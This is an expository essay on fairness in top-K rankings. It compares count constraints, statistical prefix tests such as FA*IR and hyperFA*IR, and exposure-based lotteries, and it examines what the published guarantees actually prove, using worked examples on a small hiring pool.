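# Fairness in top-K rankings: competing definitions and what can be guaranteed

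## What a fair top-K ranking is, and what is said to be missing

A top-K ranking is an ordered list of the K highest-placed candidates from a larger pool. The candidates can be people, as when an employer interviews ten of a thousand applicants, or items, as when a shopper looks only at the first page of results. Candidates outside the top K usually get nothing. Researchers in fair ranking study how the places should be divided between groups, such as women and men, when the scores used to rank candidates may reflect old prejudices and a tiny difference in score can decide who gets an interview.

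Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* that there is no widely accepted definition of top-K fairness, "nor theoretical guarantee for ...". If they are right, an employer has no agreed definition of a fair shortlist and no way to prove that software produces one.

They support the sentence with a single reference, to *iFair*, by Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), but that paper does not contain the claim. Lahoti and colleagues mostly argue that a list can satisfy a rule about groups even when people with similar qualifications are ranked far apart. They come closest to the first half of the claim when they remark that several notions of group fairness are incompatible with one another, but the works they cite for this concern classification and risk scores. Their finding on guarantees is closer to the opposite of the claim, since they could reach any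 required share of protected candidates in the top ten by adding an existing re-ranking algorithm, FA\*IR, to their own method.

The claim may still be true despite the bad citation, but the argument for it has to come from elsewhere. In the same paragraph as the claim, Zhang and colleagues describe FA\*IR as ensuring a minimum share of the protected group in the top positions, and in the next they mention lotteries over lists that achieve fairness on average, so they cannot mean that nobody has proved anything. They also complain that each of these re-ranking methods works only with its own fairness metric, so perhaps they mean that no guarantee carries over from one definition to another. The sentence is ambiguous, and "definition" and "guarantee" each have several meanings.

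### Scores, positions and utility

Every ranking here starts from scores. A score may come from a formula, such as the sum of a school grade and two test results, or from a model trained on past decisions. It stands in for merit, meaning how well suited a candidate truly is, and it can be wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six applicants for a software job. Three men have scores of .80, .79 and .78, and three women have .77, .76 and .75, where .77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all three men on top, even though, as the paper notes in passing, the average gap of .03 may come from nothing more than 3% of employers being biased.

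What this costs the women, who are the protected group here (the group a fairness requirement is meant to protect), depends on position bias: readers look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. Researchers model it by giving each position a weight, and the weight a candidate receives is that candidate's exposure. A common choice for position i is 1/log2(i+1). With these weights the three men average .71 and the three women .39, so the women get 45% less attention for scores about 4% lower. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, apparently the absolute difference between the two averages.)

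The weights are an assumption about readers, and the result can depend on it. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, ran simulated audits and found that the same ranking can look biased for or against a protected group, depending on how attention falls off down the list. This fall-off is hard to measure because good candidates tend to be at the top already and would attract clicks in any position. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that a company randomly shuffled some of its search results and found a large position bias, but a much smaller one than its earlier non-randomized data had suggested.

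The curve may be even flatter when the reader is software. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studied AI agents that search for documents and cite them. The citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5. But when the researchers replayed searches with a document moved above its competitor, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points, and on 56 new pairs the estimated effect was zero. An exposure gap depends on the weights given to each rank, so any report of the gap should include them.

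Utility is the value of a list to the person who uses it. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field, give two common versions. One is the plain sum of the K scores. The other discounts each score by its position:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{s_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the candidate at position i. The survey mentions that the base of the logarithm can be changed. Changing it does not affect percentage losses, because it multiplies every weight by the same number.

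### A pool of ten

In a small example, an employer will interview four of ten applicants, so K is 4. Group A has five applicants, with scores of .95, .90, .85, .70 and .50. Group B, the protected group, has five with scores of .80, .75, .65, .60 and .40. One possible rule gives each group two of the four places. The best list under that rule takes the top two applicants from each group and sorts them by score.

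| Position | Weight | Sorted by score | Best list with two from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A (.95) | A (.95) |
| 2 | .631 | A (.90) | A (.90) |
| 3 | .5 | A (.85) | B (.80) |
| 4 | .431 | B (.80) | B (.75) |
| Utility | | 2.287 | 2.241 |

The rule reduces utility by about 2%. The reduction depends on the weights. It is 2.9% for the plain sum of scores and 1.5% if attention falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. All of these figures assume that the scores measure merit accurately. If the scores of group B understate merit by a constant amount greater than about .093, A A B B is worth more to the employer than A A A B, so the rule increases utility.

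In A A B B, group B has half of the places but only 36% of the total attention weight, up from 17% in the sorted list. Group A also still holds both of the first two places, which matters if the employer calls people in order and stops at the first good candidate. Some rules therefore apply to every prefix, meaning the first i positions for each i up to K. For example, a rule that group B must have at least one of the first two places and two of the first four excludes A A B B and allows A B A B.

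### What the cut at K changes

Most research on fair machine learning has dealt with classification, in which a system gives each person a label such as yes or no. A lender, for example, can approve everyone who clears a threshold. Zehlike and colleagues stress that in a ranking, the outcome for one candidate depends on the outcomes for the others. Suppose group B's best applicant holds the last place in a top-four list with a score of .80. If someone from group A then applies with a score of .82, group B drops off the list, even though its applicants' scores haven't changed. With a pass mark of .80 instead of a ranking, both applicants would pass.

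Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, conclude in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that fairness definitions written for classifiers transfer imperfectly to shortlists. One such definition requires that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected. A lender can meet this requirement by approving more people, but an employer with four interview slots can give one person a slot only by taking it from another.

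The cutoff also turns a small difference in score into a large difference in outcome. Position 4 has a weight of .431 and position 5 has none, so the applicant with .80 gets an interview and the one with .75 does not. Group B can also only have a whole number of the four places, so no ranking can satisfy a rule that requires exactly 30%. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022) point out in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* that an algorithm then has to report the case as infeasible.

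Chance also affects who appears in a short list, and *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this. If four names were drawn at random from the pool of ten, 55 of the 210 possible draws, or 26%, would include at most one member of group B. The single B in the sorted list is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself.

### Many definitions

In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) describe the typical problem as maximizing utility while including a minimum fraction of each group in the top K. Such a limit on a group's numbers is a count constraint. Researchers also maximize utility under other requirements, which measure different things. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues sort the existing measures into four families: those that compare group shares in successive prefixes, those that compare exposure, those that look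 at pairs of candidates, and those that test whether a fair random process could plausibly have produced the list. They consider it still an open question how best to design a measure that allows for chance.

Researchers keep proposing new definitions. Zhang and colleagues require average exposure per group member to be equal across groups when only the first K places count. Ferrara and colleagues deal with attributes such as age or income, which most earlier methods split into bands at arbitrary thresholds. They require position and attribute to be nearly uncorrelated over the whole ranking. This is sensible for a full ranking but weak for a shortlist, because the correlation can be zero among a thousand applicants even if the top ten are all under thirty.

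Singh and Joachims conjectured in 2018 that there is no single definition of a fair ranking, because fairness depends on the context and the application. If they are right, more research will not produce one, and it is more useful to know which fairness requirement suits each use.

### What a guarantee can be

Researchers in this field use the word "guarantee" for proofs of quite different things. An employer under a legal quota needs proof that every list anyone sees meets the requirement. Gorantla and colleagues prove this for constraints that set a minimum and maximum number of candidates from each group in the top K. Their method draws a list at random from those that meet these limits. It requires that the limits can all be met at once, that each candidate's group is known, and that the order within each group is reliable. The proof covers only the number of places each group gets, so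 A A B B and B B A A equally satisfy a rule of two from each group.

A guarantee in expectation is weaker. It applies to a randomized ranking, which is a lottery over lists, and means that the requirement holds on average. For example, if a lottery yields A A A B half the time and A B B B the other half, each group has two places on average, but every list breaks the rule of two from each.

Such a promise is worth accepting because some requirements cannot be met by any single list. With weights of 1, .631, .5 and .431, no division of the four places gives both groups the same total exposure. The closest is A B B A, which gives group A 1.431 and group B 1.131. Choosing between A B B A and B A A B by coin toss makes the expected totals equal, and each list still has two from each group. The algorithm of Singh and Joachims has a guarantee that holds in expectation, and *Recommender Systems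 as Control Systems* (2026) attaches the same condition to minimum levels of average exposure across users. The average is meaningful for a job portal that shows thousands of lists, but an employer who draws one list and interviews from it sees only that list, whose exposure may differ from the average.

Other proofs concern a list's value or cost. An approximation guarantee means that this is within some factor of the best possible. Ferrara and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the fair ranking closest to the original order when every reversed pair of candidates counts the same. When pairs are weighted by their difference in score, they prove an asymptotic ratio of about 1.21 to the minimum cost, but only in a special case. Both results are for full rankings, and such results may not hold when the list is cut at K. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) concerns merging several rankings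 into one. The best earlier algorithm kept the cost of the full list within three times the minimum but had no explicit guarantee for the top K. A bound on the total cost does not provide one, because most of the error could be in the first few places. The paper closes this gap with an algorithm that finds the best fair top-K list in polynomial time.

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee. They train a scoring model to minimize F = L + C·U, where L measures poor ranking quality, U measures unequal exposure in the top K, and C sets how heavily the inequality counts. Under smoothness and boundedness assumptions, the training takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to find a point at which the expected squared gradient of F is at most ε². Such a point is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to the model barely improve F. But at a stationary point the gradient of L cancels C times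 the gradient of U, which can happen while U is well above zero. A larger C penalizes inequality more heavily but sets no limit on it. The theorem therefore does not establish that the approach satisfies fairness constraints in the top K, although Zhang and colleagues present it as providing a theoretical guarantee of this.

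## Requiring a minimum number from each group

The simplest way to require fairness in a shortlist is to count the places that each group gets. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, turned such counts into a score. They took a ranking of N candidates and compared the protected group's share of the first ten positions with its share of the whole ranking. Then they did the same for the first 20, the first 30 and so on. The top of a list matters most, so they divided the gap at position i by log2(i) before adding up the results:

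$$\text{rND} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=10,20,\ldots}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2 i}\left|\frac{S_i}{i}-\frac{S}{N}\right|$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of protected candidates in the first i positions, S is their number in the whole ranking, and Z is the largest value the sum can take. The score, called normalized discounted difference, is 0 when the shares match at every cutoff and 1 in the worst case. A variant called rKL replaces the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and also works for more than two groups. Another variant, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other candidates and is meaningful only if the protected group makes up at most half of the ranking.

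How unfair a ranking looks depends on the formula. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked almost 7,000 criminal defendants by their scores from COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that predicts reoffending. With race as the attribute, rND was 0.44 and rKL was 0.17. When they ranked the same people by number of prior arrests, rND was 0.23, which suggests noticeable unfairness, but rKL was only 0.04, which is nearly fair. Neither measure shows which group ranks higher.

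These scores also don't account for chance. If half of the 20 candidates in a ranking are protected, but only three of the first ten are, rND is 0.4. A random shuffle of the 20 names would score 0.4 or worse 18% of the time. Yang and Stoyanovich don't give a value at which a ranking becomes unfair, so an employer who needs a pass or a fail has to set limits on the counts instead.

### Limits on the top K, on prefixes and on blocks

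Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, state the usual rule for a whole shortlist. Each group i has a minimum share $\alpha_i$ and a maximum share $\beta_i$, and the number of its members in the top K must satisfy

$$\lfloor \alpha_i K \rfloor \;\le\; \text{members of group } i \text{ in the top } K \;\le\; \lceil \beta_i K \rceil$$

The left brackets round down to a whole number and the right brackets round up. If both shares are 30% and K is 4, the product is 1.2, so the group may have one or two places. The rounding is needed because no group can have exactly 30% of four places. If both shares are one half, each group must have exactly two places, so the sorted list from the pool of ten, A A A B, fails.

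Rounding down can let an employer fall well below the required percentage when the list is short. A minimum of 40% of four places is 1.6, which becomes one place, or 25%. A minimum of 12% has no effect until the list has nine places. An employer under a legal minimum should therefore round up. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (2020) does this, and rounds upper limits down. This stricter rounding can produce a contradiction. With 30% as both minimum and maximum, a list of four would need at least two members of the group and at most one.

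A list can satisfy all the limits if each group has enough candidates to meet its minimum, the minimums add up to no more than K, and the maximums, each capped at its group's size, add up to at least K. These conditions are easy to check before ranking.

A limit on the whole top K does not restrict the order within it. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (2023) defines a stricter version that applies the floor-and-ceiling rule to every prefix from a chosen length onwards. With shares of one half and a starting length of 1, this excludes A A B B, and the best allowed list from the pool of ten is A B A B. Its utility is 2.228, compared with 2.241 for A A B B and 2.287 for the sorted list, so the stricter rule lowers utility by 2.6% relative to the sorted list, instead of 2.0%.

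The limits do not have to apply at every position. The same two papers define a version that checks only every b-th prefix, with b chosen so that the shares give whole numbers without rounding. Gorantla and colleagues allow any lower and upper limits at any set of prefixes, so limiting only the top K is a special case. Ando and Yokoi prove that a fast greedy algorithm finds the ranking closest to a given one under such prefix limits.

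Even with limits on prefixes, a long stretch of the list can include no one from one group. Suppose each group must have between 25% and 75% of the first four places and of the first eight. If group B has three of the first four, it can have none of the next four and still satisfy both limits. On a website that shows four results per page, the second page would then show only group A. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* instead sets limits on every run of consecutive positions of a given length, as part of a method that also limits how far any individual can fall.

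### Where the target comes from

All these rules need a minimum number, which the mathematics does not determine. One option is to match the group's share of the pool, so that if half of the applicants belong to group B, half of the shortlist should too. This works badly when past discrimination has affected who applies. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give the example of science and engineering, where the pool is often mostly male and organisers may want a shortlist that is more balanced than the pool.

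The minimum can also come from a law or voluntary commitment. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, mention a US goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in federal agencies, and a Spanish rule that at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts must be women. They note that such rules generally don't require equal numbers, since qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, add that most countries with employment quotas for people with disabilities set them between 1% and 10%. If no law or commitment gives a number, they suggest using the group's share of the entire population. The pool may have too few candidates from the group to match that share, and a quota may not be lawful in every setting.

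A minimum can also be too low. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues point out that a fixed quota for women can leave them underrepresented if their share of the pool is larger than the quota. In the pool of ten, a 40% minimum, rounded down, allows a top four of A A A B, although half of the applicants are in group B.

One argument for setting a target is that scores can understate merit. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of nearly 25,000 US law students. In that study, students of color scored much lower than white students on the admission test, but the difference in their chances of passing the bar exam was too small to justify the gap in admission rates.

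They compare quotas with two other policies for university admissions, which are extra points for a disadvantaged group and new weights for the parts of the admission score. In their experiments on thousands of applicants, simple policies could raise the admission of disadvantaged groups without significantly lowering the quality of those admitted. The policies differ in what they fix. In the pool of ten, a bonus of between .10 and .25 points for group B would give it two of the four places. The same bonus might give it one place or three in next year's pool, whereas a quota fixes the number of places and lets the difference in scores vary. (The quotas in this study are weaker than the count constraints above, because they use a separate pass mark for each group and hold only in expectation.)

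### Allowing for chance

The floor-and-ceiling rule rejects every list that falls short of the minimum, even if a fair process would often produce the same shortfall. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed number with a statistical test in FA\*IR. They took their model of a fair process from Yang and Stoyanovich, who generated artificial rankings by tossing a biased coin for each position. With probability p, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate from the other group. FA\*IR rejects a list if this process would rarely give the protected group so few places.

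To be exact, suppose a prefix of i positions contains y protected candidates. The probability that the coin tosses produce y or fewer is

$$F(y; i, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{y} \binom{i}{j} p^j (1-p)^{i-j}$$

The prefix passes if this probability is above the significance level, which is usually 0.1, and a list passes if all its prefixes do. With p = 0.5, a prefix of three places with no protected candidates has a probability of 0.125 and passes, but a prefix of four with none has a probability of 0.0625 and fails. The list therefore needs at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. These minimum numbers depend only on p, the level and the position, so a computer can store them in a table and check any list against it.

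Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with search results from the job platform XING. The first ten results for "economist" included one woman, in first place, although women made up 27% of the first forty. With p = 0.4, a list needs at least one woman in the first five places and two in the first nine. The economist list passes at position five but fails at position nine. The results for "copywriter" also had one woman in the first ten, but she was seventh, so that list fails at position five.

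### Correcting for many tests

A list of 100 goes through 100 tests, one for each prefix, and each test can reject a fair list by chance. Even at K = 10, with p = 0.5 and a level of 0.1, the tests together reject 12.9% of the rankings that the coin-toss process generates. To keep the overall rate at 10%, Zehlike and colleagues use a lower level for each prefix. The tests overlap, since the first seven places include the first four, so a standard correction for independent tests would set the level too low and reject too few lists. Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the overall rejection rate directly and search for the level that brings it to 10%. For p = 0.5, the corrected level is 0.0207 at K = 100 and 0.0096 at K = 1,000.

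The correction weakens the requirement considerably. At K = 100, the first protected candidate can be as low as sixth place, and the whole list needs only 40 protected candidates even though p is one half. At K = 1,000, the first can be seventh. The same top six names, all from group A, would therefore fail in a list of 100 and pass in a list of 1,000. An employer who cares mainly about the first page should test only that page.

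For short lists and low targets, the original search sometimes found no suitable level. The required numbers are whole, so only a limited number of tables are possible, and the rejection rate jumps from one to the next. With K = 4 and p = 0.5, requiring a protected candidate in the first four places rejects 6.25% of coin-toss rankings, requiring one in the first three rejects 12.5%, and no table rejects exactly 10%. The improved search in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) calculates the rejection rate of each table it tries and stops at the one closest to the desired rate.

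### Building the list

The FA\*IR algorithm sorts each group by score into its own queue, then fills the ranking from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the current position, the algorithm takes the best one left. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from either queue.

With p = 0.5, this leaves the shortlist from the pool of ten unchanged. The algorithm takes the three best members of group A, then the B with .80, who is the next best candidate overall and also fills the required place. With p = 0.7, the uncorrected table requires one B in the first two places and two in the first four. The algorithm takes A (.95), then B (.80) because the table requires it, then A (.90), and finally B (.75). The correction relaxes the first requirement by one position, which changes the result to A A B B. So an employer who wants this method to secure two of the four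 places for group B has to set p well above 0.5.

Zehlike and colleagues prove that the algorithm always passes its own test if each group has at least K candidates. This is because it never fills a position without first meeting the minimum for that prefix. The guarantee holds for every list, even if the scores are wrong. If there are too few protected candidates, the top of the list still satisfies the test but the end may not.

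They also prove that, among lists that pass the test and keep each group in order of score, no other list does better on two measures of departure from score order. The first is the largest amount by which someone left off the list outscores someone on it. The second is the largest amount by which someone on the list outscores a person ranked above them. Both measures depend only on the person who loses most, so the list that is best on them need not have the highest total utility.

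The proof guarantees only that the protected group's numbers are not improbably low for a coin with bias p, so the group's share can be below p. In the largest COMPAS experiment, Zehlike and colleagues ranked about 18,000 people from least to most likely to reoffend and took the top 1,000, as a court might when it considers reduced sentences. African Americans made up 51% of the pool but only 25% of the top 1,000 by score. With p = 0.5, FA\*IR raised this to 46%, the minimum that the corrected test requires (463 of 1,000 places).

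The list as a whole lost little utility. Its NDCG, which is its position-weighted utility divided by that of the list sorted by score, was 0.986. But one candidate fell 319 places, and someone left off the list had a score 0.11 higher than someone on it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average can hide losses like these. It is also reliable only if the scores are, and critics have accused the COMPAS scores of racial bias.

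An older method, which adjusts the protected group's scores until they have the same distribution as everyone else's, did worse in the same experiment, with an NDCG of 0.978 and a largest drop of 393 places. But it also gave African Americans 51% of the places, so the comparison somewhat favors FA\*IR. In some other experiments, the original ranking already passed the test. In a German credit dataset, for instance, women made up 74% of the top 100, so with a target of 70% the algorithm returned the original list.

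### More than two groups

An employer may need to protect several groups, such as young applicants and applicants from an ethnic minority. Testing each group separately can produce conflicting requirements. With a target of 0.3 for each of two groups, both must have a candidate by position seven. If the first six positions include nobody from either group, only one group can fill the seventh. Merging the groups removes the conflict, but candidates from the higher-scoring group can fill all the protected places.

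Zehlike and colleagues saw this when they applied the merged method to COMPAS data in their 2022 paper. They selected 500 people and protected two groups, people under 25 and people aged 25 to 45, with a target of one third for each. The merged method selected nobody under 25. A joint test that kept the groups separate did select some, but it reduced NDCG by 5.8%, compared with 0.04% for the merged method. People aged 25 to 45 lost some exposure compared with the original ranking.

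The joint test replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group. It rejects a prefix if the die would rarely give all the protected groups so few places at once. A surplus in one group can partly make up for a shortage in another, so there is no single minimum for each position. With two protected groups, targets of one third and an uncorrected level of 0.1, the first four places need at least two people from one protected group or one from each. A list can therefore pass at position four without any member of one protected group. The acceptable combinations form a tree, and each path down it is an acceptable way to fill the list.

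This weakens the guarantees. The algorithm still meets the minimum numbers along the path it chooses, if every group has enough candidates. But it no longer guarantees the smallest possible loss in scores, because finding that would require comparing scores between protected groups. If scores understate the merit of black women more than that of white women, the path with the highest total score would unfairly favor white women. The algorithm therefore takes the path that the die makes most probable. Some employers may prefer to trust the scores, but then it is less clear why they need different minimums for the groups.

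The correction for many tests also has to be estimated, because the authors found no way to calculate the rejection rate directly. They simulate 10,000 rankings for each significance level they try. In an experiment with one protected group and 1,500 places, the simulated version rejected a ranking that the exact version accepted. They recommend the original method when there is only one protected group.

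### Drawing from a finite pool

A coin has no memory, but a pool of applicants runs down. If the first three places go to group A, the remaining seven applicants in the pool of ten include five from group B, and the chance that a random draw picks one of them next is 5/7 instead of 1/2. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues build this into hyperFA\*IR, which compares a list with a random draw from the actual pool. If the pool has n candidates and $n_p$ of them are protected, the probability of finding y or fewer in the first i places is

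$$F_i(y) = \sum_{j=0}^{y} \frac{\binom{n_p}{j}\binom{n-n_p}{i-j}}{\binom{n}{i}}$$

A test based on random draws from a finite pool is stricter than one based on coin tosses, because the draws vary less. The difference becomes noticeable when the list takes more than about a tenth of the pool or when the protected group is small. For a search engine with an enormous or unknown number of pages, the authors recommend the coin-toss test. To correct for many tests, they shuffle the pool repeatedly, record each shuffled list's lowest probability at any prefix, and set the significance level so that 10% of the shuffles fail. About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate these probabilities to within 0.001, with 90% confidence.

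They tried both tests on students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In a group of 56, 58% came from poorer families, and these students were underrepresented almost everywhere except at the very top. Only 4.1% of random shuffles would look as bad, so the finite-pool test rejected the ranking at the 10% level. The coin-toss test also rejected it, though less clearly. The tests disagreed on another group, in which women were overrepresented and all appeared in roughly the top 70%, leaving only men at the bottom. The finite-pool test rejected this ranking with a score of 1.7%, while the coin-toss test accepted it.

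HyperFA\*IR repairs a list in the same way as FA\*IR but uses a different table. When the target is the pool share, the table never requires more protected candidates than the pool contains, so there is no need for K candidates in each group. For other targets, the method changes how likely each protected candidate is to be drawn. If 30% of the pool is protected and the target is one half, each protected candidate gets 2.33 times the weight of an unprotected candidate. The expected protected share is one half for the first place but moves towards 30% as the pool runs down, so this version does not suit a legal quota of one half for the whole list. The method handles only two groups.

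The table below gives the smallest number of B candidates that each rule allows in the first i places. The target is one half, the pool has five candidates from each group, and both tests use a significance level of 0.1 without correction.

| First i places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
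| Coin-toss test (FA\*IR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finite-pool test (hyperFA\*IR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The sorted shortlist, A A A B, fails the floor rule, which requires two Bs in four places, but passes the coin-toss test, which requires one. It fails the finite-pool test at the first three places, because only 10 of the 120 ways to draw three applicants include no B, a probability of 0.083. Correcting for multiple tests does not change this result, because the tests on all four prefixes together also reject only 8.3% of random draws.

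The list fails only narrowly, however. It would pass at a level of 0.05, and also at 0.1 if the employer tested only the whole shortlist, because 26% of random draws have at most one B in four places. The repair is also small. The algorithm moves the B with .80 from fourth place to third, producing A A B A. If the employer interviews all four, the same people get an interview as before.

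## Requiring a fair share of attention

A limit on group counts treats all the positions it covers as equal, so a rule requiring two from each group accepts the ranking A A B B. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) notes that groups balanced in number can still differ in visibility. An exposure requirement addresses this by setting a target for the attention each group receives.

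Requiring a fair share of attention also allows trade-offs that prefix tests forbid. Zehlike and colleagues point out in their survey that a group that misses first place can make up for it further down, as group B partly does in the ranking A B B A.

### From lists to probabilities

A single list often cannot divide attention equally, as the pool of ten showed, so Singh and Joachims look for a lottery over lists that is fair on average. But giving every possible list a probability becomes infeasible as the number of applicants and the length of the list grow. Ten applicants can be ranked into 5,040 different top fours, and a thousand can be ranked into about 10³⁰ different top tens.

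They avoid this by working with a much smaller table. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that candidate i takes position j. For a thousand applicants and ten places, the table has only 10,000 entries, and these are enough to calculate exposure and utility. If position j has weight $v_j$ and candidate i has score $s_i$, the candidate's expected exposure and the lottery's expected utility are

$$e_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\qquad U = \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j$$

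The weights and scores are known numbers, so both expressions are linear in the unknown probabilities. A rule that compares the exposure of two groups is linear too. The task is therefore a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently and exactly:

$$\max_P\; U \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = 1,\quad \sum_j P_{ij} \le 1,\quad P_{ij} \ge 0,\quad \text{and the fairness rule}$$

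The conditions on P ensure that every position is filled and that no candidate holds two at once. Singh and Joachims wrote the program for full rankings, in which every candidate has a position and each row adds up to exactly 1. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) extended it to lists that stop at K.

If the two groups must have equal exposure, this is the best table for the pool of ten. The other six applicants have zeros everywhere.

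| Candidate | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (.95) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (.80) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A (.90) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B (.75) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An employer needs whole lists, and by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such table is a weighted average of single lists. To find these lists, a program picks one that uses only entries above zero, gives it a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses, subtracts that probability from each of those entries, and repeats until nothing is left. For lists that stop at K, Heuss and colleagues add a column with each candidate's probability of missing the list, so that nobody who is certain of a place is left out. In the example, the program can pick A B B A with probability one half, which leaves B A A B for the other half. Each group then has an expected exposure of 1.281.

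Randomizing a full ranking of n candidates takes at most (n−1)² + 1 lists, or 82 for ten candidates. The website draws one of them for each visitor. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the visitor's identity, so someone who repeats a search sees the same list. Attention is then shared fairly only across visitors as a group, and any one employer may keep seeing a list that favors group A.

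The lottery is guaranteed to meet the fairness rule in expectation and to have the highest expected utility of any lottery that does. This guarantee assumes that the scores and weights are correct and that at least one lottery can meet the rule.

### Three rules for dividing attention

Singh and Joachims write three fairness rules in this form. All of them use averages over every member of a group, including those who never make the list. For group A, with |A| members, the average exposure, average score and average number of expected clicks are

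$$\bar e_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i \qquad\quad \bar s_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} s_i \qquad\quad \bar c_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} s_i\, e_i$$

The expression for clicks assumes that a reader clicks on a candidate they see and find relevant, so the probability of a click is exposure times score.

Demographic parity requires equal average exposure, whatever the scores:

$$\bar e_A = \bar e_B$$

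The disparate treatment constraint makes average exposure proportional to average score:

$$\frac{\bar e_A}{\bar s_A} = \frac{\bar e_B}{\bar s_B}$$

The disparate impact constraint does the same for clicks, which are closer to what a candidate actually gains from a ranking:

$$\frac{\bar c_A}{\bar s_A} = \frac{\bar c_B}{\bar s_B}$$

In the pool of ten, the average score is .78 in group A and .64 in group B. Solving the linear program for each rule gives these results:

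| Rule | A best lottery | Group B's share of attention | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A A A B always | 17% | 2.287 |
| Demographic parity | A B B A 50%, B A A B 50% | 50% | 2.195 |
| Disparate treatment | A B B A 92%, B A A B 8% | 45% | 2.214 |
| Disparate impact | A B A B 45%, B A A B 55% | 49% | 2.197 |

Demographic parity lowers utility by 4.0%, and the disparate treatment constraint lowers it by 3.2%. The difference between the two losses grows when the groups' scores are further apart. In Singh and Joachims's example of three men and three women with nearly equal scores, demographic parity lowers utility by only 0.4%. When they reduce the women's scores to .03, .02 and .01, demographic parity still produces the same lottery, since it does not depend on scores, and the loss rises to about 21%.

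Demographic parity also depends on who counts as an applicant. If five more people from group B apply, all with scores near zero, group B becomes entitled to two thirds of the attention. Under the disparate treatment constraint, the group sizes cancel out and a group's total exposure depends on its total score, so these five applications barely change each group's share. An employer who chooses demographic parity should therefore first decide who meets the minimum qualifications.

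The disparate treatment constraint can be impossible to meet. With three men, three women and logarithmic weights, the men get at most 1.82 times as much exposure as the women, even when they hold the top three places. If their average score is more than 1.82 times the women's, no lottery is proportional and the linear program has no solution. Singh and Joachims propose adding candidates from the higher-scoring group or from neither group, which widens the range of possible exposures. Cutting the list at K can also widen this range. In the pool of ten, either group could fill all four places, so every ratio is possible. But a group with only one member can get at most the weight of the first place, which is 39% of the total.

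In the pool of ten, the disparate impact constraint is almost the same as demographic parity, although it looks like a stricter form of proportionality. The score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If everyone within each group had the same score, it would cancel out, and the rule would require equal exposure. In a group of one person it always cancels, so applying the rule to individuals gives everyone the same exposure regardless of score.

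None of these rules protects individual members of a group. In the lottery for demographic parity, the best member of group B has an expected exposure of 0.815, the next has 0.465, and the other three have none.

### Fair on average, unfair in every list

An even lottery between A A A A and B B B B also gives each group an expected exposure of 1.281. It satisfies demographic parity exactly, although every list excludes one group. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of lottery on a recruiting platform, which picks one of two groups by coin toss and shows the recruiter that group's ten best members. The paper notes that such lists may violate a company's own diversity policy.

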